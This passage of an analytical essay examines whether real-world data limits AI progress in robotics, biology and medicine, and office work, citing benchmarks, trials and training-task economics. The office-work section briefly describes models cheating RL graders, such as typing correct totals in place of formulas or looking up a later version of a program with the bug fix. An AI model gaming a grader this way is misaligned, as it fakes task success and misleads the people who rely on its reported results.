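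Even so, the result shows that robots can do a narrow job in a real factory most of the time. It is much weaker evidence of how they learned to do it. The leading developers do not appear to have published how much real robot data they used for their 2026 systems, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of Gemini Robotics 2.5's skill came from demonstrations rather than from simulation or general video.

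### Language models that control robots

The other recent results are more surprising because they come from general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to deliver checkmate, making pour-over coffee and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout, lighting and task details.

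OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. All the models could walk to a goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them put any laundry in the washing machine.

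Those failures happened inside a simulator, so a mismatch between simulation and reality can't explain them. The models lacked the skill even in the simpler simulated world. The successes are more encouraging for Davidson, because five practice episodes are far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations that robot companies record. Astra had very little experience with this body and made up for it with general knowledge and the ability to write code.

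Anthropic found that language models mostly fail at controlling robots when they have to move each joint themselves, but can do real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. A language model can supply the plan while a program like HOVER, which learned in simulation, keeps the robot balanced. A developer can therefore switch to a better planner without retraining the robot to balance.

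A test on physical robots suggests the skill extends beyond simulators. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done in 143 earlier attempts on the benchmark. Other tasks required some physical reasoning, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach.

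Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump in an index that combines several robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve during that year, but it improved sharply in the three months that followed. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

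The number of robots at work can't have grown enough in three months to explain a jump like that. Better general models are a more likely cause, and companies make those mostly in data centres. This counts against the view that physical skill must wait for robots to spread through the economy. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links the first Astra model's ability to its strong spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated with computer models of a house and a car transmission. An OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it painted a convincing Golden Gate Bridge.

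The skill may not have come entirely from digital work. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that OpenAI is building its own robot models, so it may have trained Astra on robot data as well. If it did, the improvement would still be evidence against the need for wide deployment, because it would suggest that a company can collect enough robot data without selling robots. But it would be weaker evidence for Davidson's idea that digital practice can teach physical skills.

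### How much of the learning moved into simulation

Waymo now does more than nine tenths of its driving miles in simulation. A real mile may teach more or less than a simulated one, so this share does not set an upper limit on how much simulation contributes. Waymo still needed general video and recordings from its own sensors to build the simulator, and it needs real traffic to find out how often events happen and whether its cars are safe. For balance and walking, engineers can train a policy almost entirely in simulation, and they need real data mainly to measure the robot and check the result. For handling objects, there is no credible figure for how much physical practice simulation can replace. Demonstrations have been the standard training method. Language models have recently done well on some tasks with very little practice, but they still fail at most tasks that involve soft or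 awkward objects.

The remaining need for real data is much easier to meet when mistakes do little harm. XDOF used six workstations to run 480 trials in a day. A company with 600 workstations could run 48,000 a day in one large building, which would be expensive but would take far less than the whole economy. An AI company could do this during a software-only explosion if it had bought the robots beforehand. It could not do the same for driving in traffic or lifting frail patients out of bed, where a failed trial could injure someone. In those jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor's limit would still apply to a very efficient learner, because people would want to see it succeed on a small scale before allowing a larger trial.

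## Biology and medicine: results that must come from laboratories and patients

Safety is not the only thing that makes medicine slow. Cells in a dish take days to grow even when nothing can go wrong, and nobody can look up the result of an experiment that no one has done. Biologists run experiments for three purposes, and computers can replace them to a different degree in each case:

- **To train a model.** Measurements show the model what real proteins, cells or patients do. Synthetic data can multiply these examples, and a more sample-efficient learner needs fewer of them.
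- **To check a proposal.** A model suggests a drug, and a laboratory finds out whether it works. Simulation can eliminate bad suggestions beforehand, and a better model makes fewer of them, but somebody still has to test the rest.
- **To learn a fact nobody knows.** A simulation can reveal such a fact only if it follows from rules and measurements that are already in the computer.

Davidson's argument about learning algorithms mainly concerns training. A perfect learner could become an expert biologist from very few examples and still not know whether a particular drug slows Alzheimer's disease, because the best human biologists don't know either.

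An AI company doesn't need results from laboratories or patients to improve its software, so the need for such results would not stop a software-only explosion, but it would limit how quickly the resulting AI could cure people.

### How AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment often means growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have collected the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2, the program that made accurate predictions of protein shapes routine. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing those structures would cost about $17 billion.

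AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to predict each atom's position and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. This takes a lot of real-world data besides the structures. One of the databases AlphaFold 2 searched held more than two billion sequences, and the system's accuracy dropped substantially when it found fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein.

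CASP, the main competition in protein structure prediction, judges predictions against crystal structures that have not yet been published, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

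Part of this accuracy came from synthetic data, which Google DeepMind produced in four steps:

1. Researchers trained a first network on measured structures.
2. The network predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences.
3. The researchers kept only the predictions it was confident about.
4. They trained a new network from scratch, taking three of every four examples from the predictions and the fourth from the measured structures.

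The new network was often given only part of a protein, or fewer related proteins, so it had to reproduce the first network's predictions from less information. Google DeepMind reported that this made the program considerably more accurate, so training a new model on an earlier model's output can improve its predictions about the physical world. But these predictions supplemented the experimental data rather than replacing it, because the first network could not have made reliable predictions without measured structures.

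Later models extended the method to new problems, and they mostly needed new kinds of measurement. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In a test on 428 proteins, each with a small molecule attached, it put the molecule in nearly the right place about 76% of the time. It could learn this because the Protein Data Bank also contains structures of such combinations. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also predicts how strongly a molecule binds, which required a large collection of laboratory measurements of binding strength.

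These models are weaker where measurements are scarce. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of them on about 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply when a small molecule bound in a way unlike anything in that data. Reed would expect this from a gap in coverage. A better learning algorithm might not have the same trouble, because the way a molecule binds follows from known laws of physics, and enough computing power could in principle calculate it without further experiments. But it could not calculate which molecules a human body tolerates for thirty years, because nobody has a complete description of a human body to start from.

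### A 21-hour search through DNA databases

Biologists have also collected far more data than they have looked at. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe databases that hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Ordinary search programs look for features that somebody specified in advance. A human expert might notice other unusual features, but could not read that much DNA.

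Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude agents to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed the work, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

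One agent made the main discovery during a side investigation, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and between 3 and 21 copies of a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

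Other scientists may have noticed the pattern first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this but had shared unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves, but on either account the pattern was in DNA that biologists had already sequenced, and finding it took no new experiment.

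Discovering ART did not reveal what it does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests they are useful to it. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown after an edit on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement. No laboratory follow-up appears to have come out since.

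Five weeks is very short compared with the time CRISPR itself took to develop. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005, three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with virus databases and found matches, which suggested that CRISPR was a defence against viruses. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. AI agents could have made the 2005 comparison within hours of the virus sequences becoming available, but they would still have needed the 2007 experiments, in which researchers exposed bacteria to viruses to see which bacteria survived.

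Because of this need for experiments, Anthropic built its own laboratory, with one team that both trains Claude in biology and tests its ideas. An AI company can therefore get some real-world data by hiring a few biologists, without deploying anything.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a backlog in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, run by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking results.

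The answers fit that conclusion but are weak evidence for it. They come from scientists' own impressions, and few scientists count their untested hypotheses. The survey also covered many fields, including some whose hypotheses can be tested without a laboratory. A quarter of the scientists reported the opposite trend.

Discoveries can increase even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number it produces from ten to twenty a month, the backlog grows by 120 a year. But scientists who can tell which ideas are more promising will test the better half and make more discoveries than before. Most of the ideas left in the backlog may not be worth testing.

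Records of how scientists use AI are more reliable than scientists' recollections. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. This supports the idea that AI mostly helps with desk work, although one message about experimental design could matter more than a hundred about grammar.

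### Getting more from each experiment

Scientists can respond to a shortage of experiments by running them faster, simulating some of them, or choosing them better. All three approaches have produced results in the past two years.

**Automated laboratories** use robots to do the pipetting. Adaptyv, a company that tests proteins, lets people and AI agents send it a protein sequence over the internet. Its machines turn the sequence into DNA, make the protein and measure what it does. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next set. The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and reduced the cost of making it by 40%.

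Those 36,000 experiments took only six rounds. Robots can make each round much larger, but they can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner, so they help most with problems where scientists can try thousands of approaches at once.

**Models of cells**, which aim to predict how a cell responds to a drug or a changed gene, are much less advanced than models of protein structure. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models predict changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers switch on two genes at once. None of the models beat a very simple method that measures the effect of each gene separately and adds the two together. Because this method assumes that genes don't interact, the models had apparently learned little about the interactions that make cells hard to understand.

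A poor simulation can still help researchers choose which experiments to run. Google and Yale University used a model called C2S-Scale to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, looking for one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system under specific conditions. In October 2025 they reported that one of the predicted drugs, silmitasertib, had worked in human cells. When it was combined with a low dose of an immune signal, the cells displayed roughly 50% more of the molecules that make them visible to the immune system. The model replaced thousands of preliminary tests, but researchers still needed a laboratory to confirm this prediction, and a result in cells does not show that the drug would work in patients.

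**Better choice of experiments** means proposing candidates that are more likely to work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed binders (small proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22% and 35% of individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. If designs succeed independently, a team with a 12% success rate has to test 24 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a team with a 30% success rate has to test nine.

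That reduces the cost more than the waiting time, because a laboratory can test 24 designs at once as easily as nine. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the physical tests, which two outside firms carried out, still take weeks. It saves much more time when researchers have to run tests one after another, as drug companies often do in costly trials. Anthropic acknowledges in pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* that a binder is only a first step towards a drug. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough and not poison the patient.

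### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts most of these limits and still expects enormous progress. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much more intelligence would help with different problems. The essay lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow others.
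- **Missing data.** Amodei, like Kevin Kelly, gives the example of particle physics.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a superintelligence couldn't predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei argues that these limits are strict in the short run but looser over time, because an intelligent system can find ways around them. It might design an experiment in a dish to replace one in an animal, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. He therefore wants people to think of AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including directing experiments, and not only as a tool for analysing data.

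The essay's main evidence is historical. Amodei attributes much of the progress in biology to a few discoveries, made perhaps once a year, such as CRISPR and new ways to read DNA or see inside cells. The same researchers often make several of them, frequently on small budgets and years after they became possible. Amodei concludes that talent is scarcer than data or equipment, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. But Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

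CRISPR fits this account well, but discoveries look easy in hindsight. Biologists notice many odd patterns, and nobody in 1987 could tell that CRISPR would matter more than the rest. The enzyme search, an early test of Amodei's idea, has so far shown that AI can find candidates quickly, but it hasn't yet shown that AI can find important ones.

For the forecast to fit 50 years of progress into five, delays that nothing can shorten must make up no more than a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials alone could exceed that limit. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, calculated that successful drugs in the decade to 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from their first test in people to approval. Without faster trials, a drug that AI invented in the first year of the compressed century would not reach patients until after the period had ended.

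### How long trials have to follow patients

Paperwork, finding patients and gaps between trials take up some of those ten years, and AI could shorten all three. AI could also reduce the number of failures. BIO found that only about 8% of the drugs that enter human testing win approval, so if every drug succeeded, companies would need about a twelfth as many trial programmes to produce the same number of new medicines. Each programme would still take time, and how long would depend on how well the drug works.

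Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or ambiguous effects, and the statistics support this. Suppose 2,000 patients in a trial take a drug, another 2,000 take a placebo, and 5% of the placebo group die each year. The trial has to continue until enough people have died to show that any difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck. The table uses the standard requirements of a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

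| How much the drug lowers the death rate | Deaths needed in both groups | Length of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| By a fifth | about 840 | a little over 5 years |
| By a half | about 90 | about 7 months |
| By three quarters | about 22 | about 2 months |

An AI that invented much better drugs would therefore get its answers much sooner, even if it followed all the rules and tested the drugs on real people. For example, the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine had more than 43,000 volunteers and reached its final result after only 170 cases of the disease, 162 of them in the placebo group. That was enough cases because the vaccine worked so well, and they took only a few months to accumulate because the virus was spreading so fast.

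Intelligence helps much less when the outcome is slow to appear. If a drug is supposed to prevent dementia in people who are now 50, hardly anyone in the treatment or control group will develop dementia in the first fifteen years, however good the drug is. Side effects can be slow to appear too. A trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, but if the side effect appears only after ten years, adding more people won't reveal it in the second year.

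Transformer gives the example of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. That may be right for a pill that people start taking at 25. A trial in 80-year-olds could be much shorter, since roughly 5% of them die each year (see table). It would show whether the drug helps people who are already old, but not whether taking it from youth adds decades of life.

Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or a chemical in the blood. These substitutes can mislead in the same way as the test scores that worry Reed. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. But a large trial that counted deaths found more than twice as many among patients on two of the drugs as among those on a placebo.

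AI could look for better substitutes for long-term outcomes in blood samples that hospitals and research projects have stored for decades, along with records of what later happened to the donors. This would save years of waiting because those outcomes are already recorded. But none of the donors took a newly invented drug, so doctors would still have to follow some of its first patients for as long as its effects take to appear.

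## Office and professional work: recordings, practice environments and company records

Most office work can be checked without waiting decades for the result. A bookkeeper, for example, finds out within minutes whether the accounts balance. People also already know how to do nearly every office job, so AI companies need to get that knowledge into a form a model can learn from. At present, they mainly pay experts to demonstrate their work or build RL environments in which models can practise it.

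### Paying bankers to build spreadsheets

Junior investment bankers spend much of their time on financial models, spreadsheets that forecast a company's performance and estimate its value. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests AI agents on this work. The agents must carry figures such as past accounts through dozens of interdependent steps, so a loan counted twice near the beginning will distort the results that follow.

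OpenAI has hired former investment bankers to demonstrate their work. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) described a secretive effort called Project Mercury, in which more than 100 of them earned $150 an hour. Each banker wrote a simple request for a financial model, then built the model in Excel, usually completing one a week. A reviewer commented on the work, and the banker fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems. The bankers had to follow industry conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages.

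At that rate, 100 people would produce about 5,000 financial models a year. If each took ten hours, the set would cost OpenAI about $7.5 million, which is very little for a company of its size. But 5,000 examples are far fewer than the millions that Davidson thinks today's algorithms might need for each job.

### Inside a practice task

In an account written for job applicants, Mechanize compares an RL task to the take-home test employers give candidates. An engineer looks for something that leading models do badly, writes a task around it and builds an automatic grader. The engineer then reads many failed attempts to make sure the model is at fault and not the task. One person does all this in about a week, spending most of that time making the grader reliable. AI agents write most of the code.

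Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, but other suppliers build environments for office work. Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Excel in which a model has to summarise revenue by region. Such a task might work as follows:

1. The builder fills the copy with 5,000 rows of invented sales and writes a request for the summary.
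2. The model receives the request and a picture of the screen. It can click, type or run a formula, and the copy responds as Excel would.
3. When the model stops, a program compares its summary with a correct one. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
4. The model makes 64 separate attempts. The training procedure compares each score with the average and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

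If two of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above average and has a strong effect on the model. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks a model could solve at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. Builders therefore have to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

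The grader in this example is easy to cheat. A model could type the correct totals into the cells instead of formulas, and the summary would be wrong as soon as somebody corrected a sale. To prevent this, the builder could change a few sales after the model stops and check that the totals change too. Models have found cleverer tricks in programming tasks, such as looking up a later version of the program that already contained the bug fix. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* says that the model must be able to solve the task, but only in the intended way.

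A grader can also give good work a low score. In one of Mechanize's examples, the task was to upload work to the main branch, the official version of the program. The model copied the project and uploaded its work to the main branch of that copy, so it got zero. Faults in the imitation software can be just as harmful. Latent Space's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* warns that a model may learn to rely on a button that the real program doesn't have.

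### What limits the supply of tasks

Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack might cost $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Paying more for a task can make sense because training on it also uses a lot of compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that one attempt at a task would soon use 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at the prices of the time. With 64 attempts per training run, a company would spend $480 on compute for the task in each run, or $2,400 over five runs. They argued that spending that much compute on a $100 task that taught the model little would be wasteful, and predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company sells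 expensive tasks, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. They could afford much more, since they spend tens of billions on compute. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. But if each task took one engineer a week, as it does at Mechanize, building them all would take 10,000 engineers about a year.

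Some tasks also require experts who are hard to find. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, including tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. These tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many" of them to hire, and that a supplier that tries to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

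One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, and that managing them and checking their work is harder. How hard experts are to find probably depends on the field, because there are many more former bankers than people who excel at attacking AI systems. During an intelligence explosion, AI workers could write millions of tasks, so a shortage of engineers would no longer matter much. Checking the tasks would be harder to automate, since a model that can't identify a good insurance decision can't check whether a grader rewards one.

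### How well models do professional work

OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the best model in one update won or tied about 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis has since tested newer models on *GDPval-AA v2.1*, where Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but that version ranks models against one another and doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

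Models do much worse on complete freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 real projects, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. The index includes a lot of animation, architecture and 3D design, so it is a less direct measure of ordinary office work than its name implies.

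Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and several related tests use specialised professional tasks. The table shows the best results, and those from Snorkel AI are from autumn 2026.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce a piece of work from a detailed brief | about 74% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Complete long tasks, often in specialist software | 45.9% |
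| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Make insurance decisions from scattered, incomplete evidence | 30.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project | 15.8% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Build a financial model in a spreadsheet | 15.8% |

MBABench tests the skill that Project Mercury's bankers demonstrated. About a year after news of the project appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the benchmark but failed more than four fifths of the tasks. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on the bankers' work. Astra did half as well in ChatGPT as in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can matter as much as its training.

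Agents do much of the work correctly on some tasks they fail. On Agents' Last Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks but earned 77.4% of the available credit. Agents are also inconsistent. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), the best model answered only 54% of questions about spreadsheets and documents correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, about 88% of its individual answers would be right, but an employer would still have to check all of them to find the mistakes.

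Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires contact with clients and work that can be judged only after a long time.

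The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge to agree with people about earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

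This is better evidence for Reed's worry about Goodhart's law than the SWE-bench figure, because the automatic judge became less accurate as the models improved. Some of the error may come from adjusting the judge to fit the earlier models. But people also accepted more of the newer models' work, and the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. The models did make real progress, though a developer using the judge would have overestimated it.

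### Whether practice in one field helps in another

The number of practice tasks AI companies need depends largely on transfer, meaning how much practice at one task helps with others. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs that a language model could attempt in text. If a company divided its 500,000 practice tasks evenly among these, it would have about 80 for each. That might be plenty if practice at checking invoices also helped with checking contracts, but very few if it didn't.

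Mertens and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers and found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. This is evidence against Reed's view that progress comes one repair at a time, but it isn't decisive, because AI companies train models on many fields at once, and thousands of separate repairs could also produce a smooth overall trend.

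There is also evidence that companies have to work on each field deliberately. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued in 2025 that AI researchers solve the fields they focus on, and that AI companies buy training data closely resembling popular tests. It also gave an example of accidental transfer, in which training the open model Tülu 3 on a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples made it better at mathematics. A supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, do less than other tasks to improve a model's other abilities.

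GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar puzzle as efficiently as a person, but it still fails at most of a junior banker's spreadsheet tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model can explore and solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, up from 7.8% for the previous model. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Davidson could reply that Astra has the beginnings of a fast learning method and lacks only banking experience, and Reed that OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar puzzles and says it also gave Astra targeted training for professional work. An AI company could learn more by excluding all insurance tasks from a model's training and measuring how much the model still improved at insurance.

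In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson says transfer from reinforcement learning has been fairly limited so far, but his plan for the rest of the economy relies on a new learning algorithm, not on this transfer.

### A thousand people for four months

Davidson proposes recording 1,000 people in each job for four months. This would give 333 years of experience per job, slightly more than his figure of 300 years, or about 600,000 hours at 1,800 working hours a year.

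The cost is manageable. The American survey O*NET divides the economy into roughly 1,000 occupations, so at 1,000 people per occupation, the plan would need about a million people. Paying each of them $10,000 to be recorded would cost $10 billion. But many occupations contain very different jobs, so an AI company might have to record several times as many people.

If a person takes three years to become good at a job, 333 years is about 100 times as much experience as a human trainee needs. That wouldn't be enough for today's training methods. Davidson estimates that models learn from at least 100,000 times as much data as people do. If the same gap applied to learning a job, the algorithm would have to become about 1,000 times more data-efficient. A model with broad knowledge might need a smaller improvement, as the grid-game results suggest.

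Years of experience are also a misleading unit, because some tasks come up much more often than others. The table assumes 85 working days of recording.

| Task | How often each person does it | Examples from 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice | 40 times a day | 3.4 million |
| Building a financial model | Once a week | 17,000 |
| Preparing an annual budget | Once a year | about 330 |
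| Deciding on a merger and learning five years later whether it paid off | Once in several years | No complete examples |

An AI company might be able to automate invoices with today's algorithms, but automating financial models would require more efficient ones. The number of budgets could be anywhere from none to 1,000, because many companies prepare them in the same season.

Recording many people at once is a good way to capture rare problems that occur at random. If each worker meets a certain kind of fraud once every ten years, the recordings should contain about 33 cases. This approach doesn't work for events that affect everyone at the same time. Recordings of a thousand bankers in a calm year would not show how to handle a financial crisis, while one banker with a thirty-year career has probably lived through at least one.

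Recordings also leave out most of what people think. A screen recording may show an analyst lowering a growth forecast from 5% to 3%, but not that the customer's finance director sounded nervous on the phone. The analyst could explain each decision aloud, but this would slow the work, and people often don't know how they reached a judgement. McIntyre told Transformer that recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson expects the new algorithm to cope with messy data, since human trainees do. But trainees can also ask questions, try the work themselves and get corrections, so the AI would probably need some supervised practice too.

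Reed expects difficulties like this to add several years to an AI takeoff. If each attempt takes four months of recording and three months of training and trials, three attempts in a row would take 21 months, plus the time needed to sign up workers and their employers. Several years is therefore plausible if every attempt needs new recordings, but much too long if the company could reuse the old ones and needed only to improve its training method.

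### Why firms may keep their records

Old company records can help train AI on tasks whose outcomes take years. A bank has loan applications from fifteen years ago and knows which borrowers repaid, so an AI could learn from those decisions without the wait. But the bank doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and its files record its decisions more often than its reasons.

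Firms have a strong reason to keep these records private. An insurer that is unusually good at spotting fraud, for example, has an advantage over its rivals. If it lets an AI company train on its files, that company can sell the same skill to every other insurer. Reed suggests Europe has a lot of valuable data of this kind because of its long history of science and industry.

Davidson first answers that the AI company can pay the insurer more than its advantage is worth. Suppose the insurer's skill earns it $50 million a year, while an AI with the same skill would save the whole industry $500 million. If the AI company could collect a good part of those savings, it could pay the insurer twice what the skill earns and still make a profit. It might pay in its own shares. Davidson admits that a chief executive might refuse because they want to keep running the business, or might hold out for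 a higher price. Holding out works best when nobody else has similar data. If ten insurers have equally useful files, each has to worry that another will sell first.

He finds his second answer more convincing. The AI company could train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it, so the firm would keep its advantage. But this would leave far less data. An insurer's ten marine claims specialists would produce only 3.3 years of experience in four months, compared with 333 years from 1,000 people. The plan would then need an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person, with no margin.

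Some firms have begun to train models for their own use. *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, discusses a legal environment built with lawyers from top firms and reports large gains on specialised tasks from modest amounts of compute. Other businesses are working directly with AI companies. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and the biology software company Benchling, and between OpenAI and the online commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Amazon, however, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping tool.

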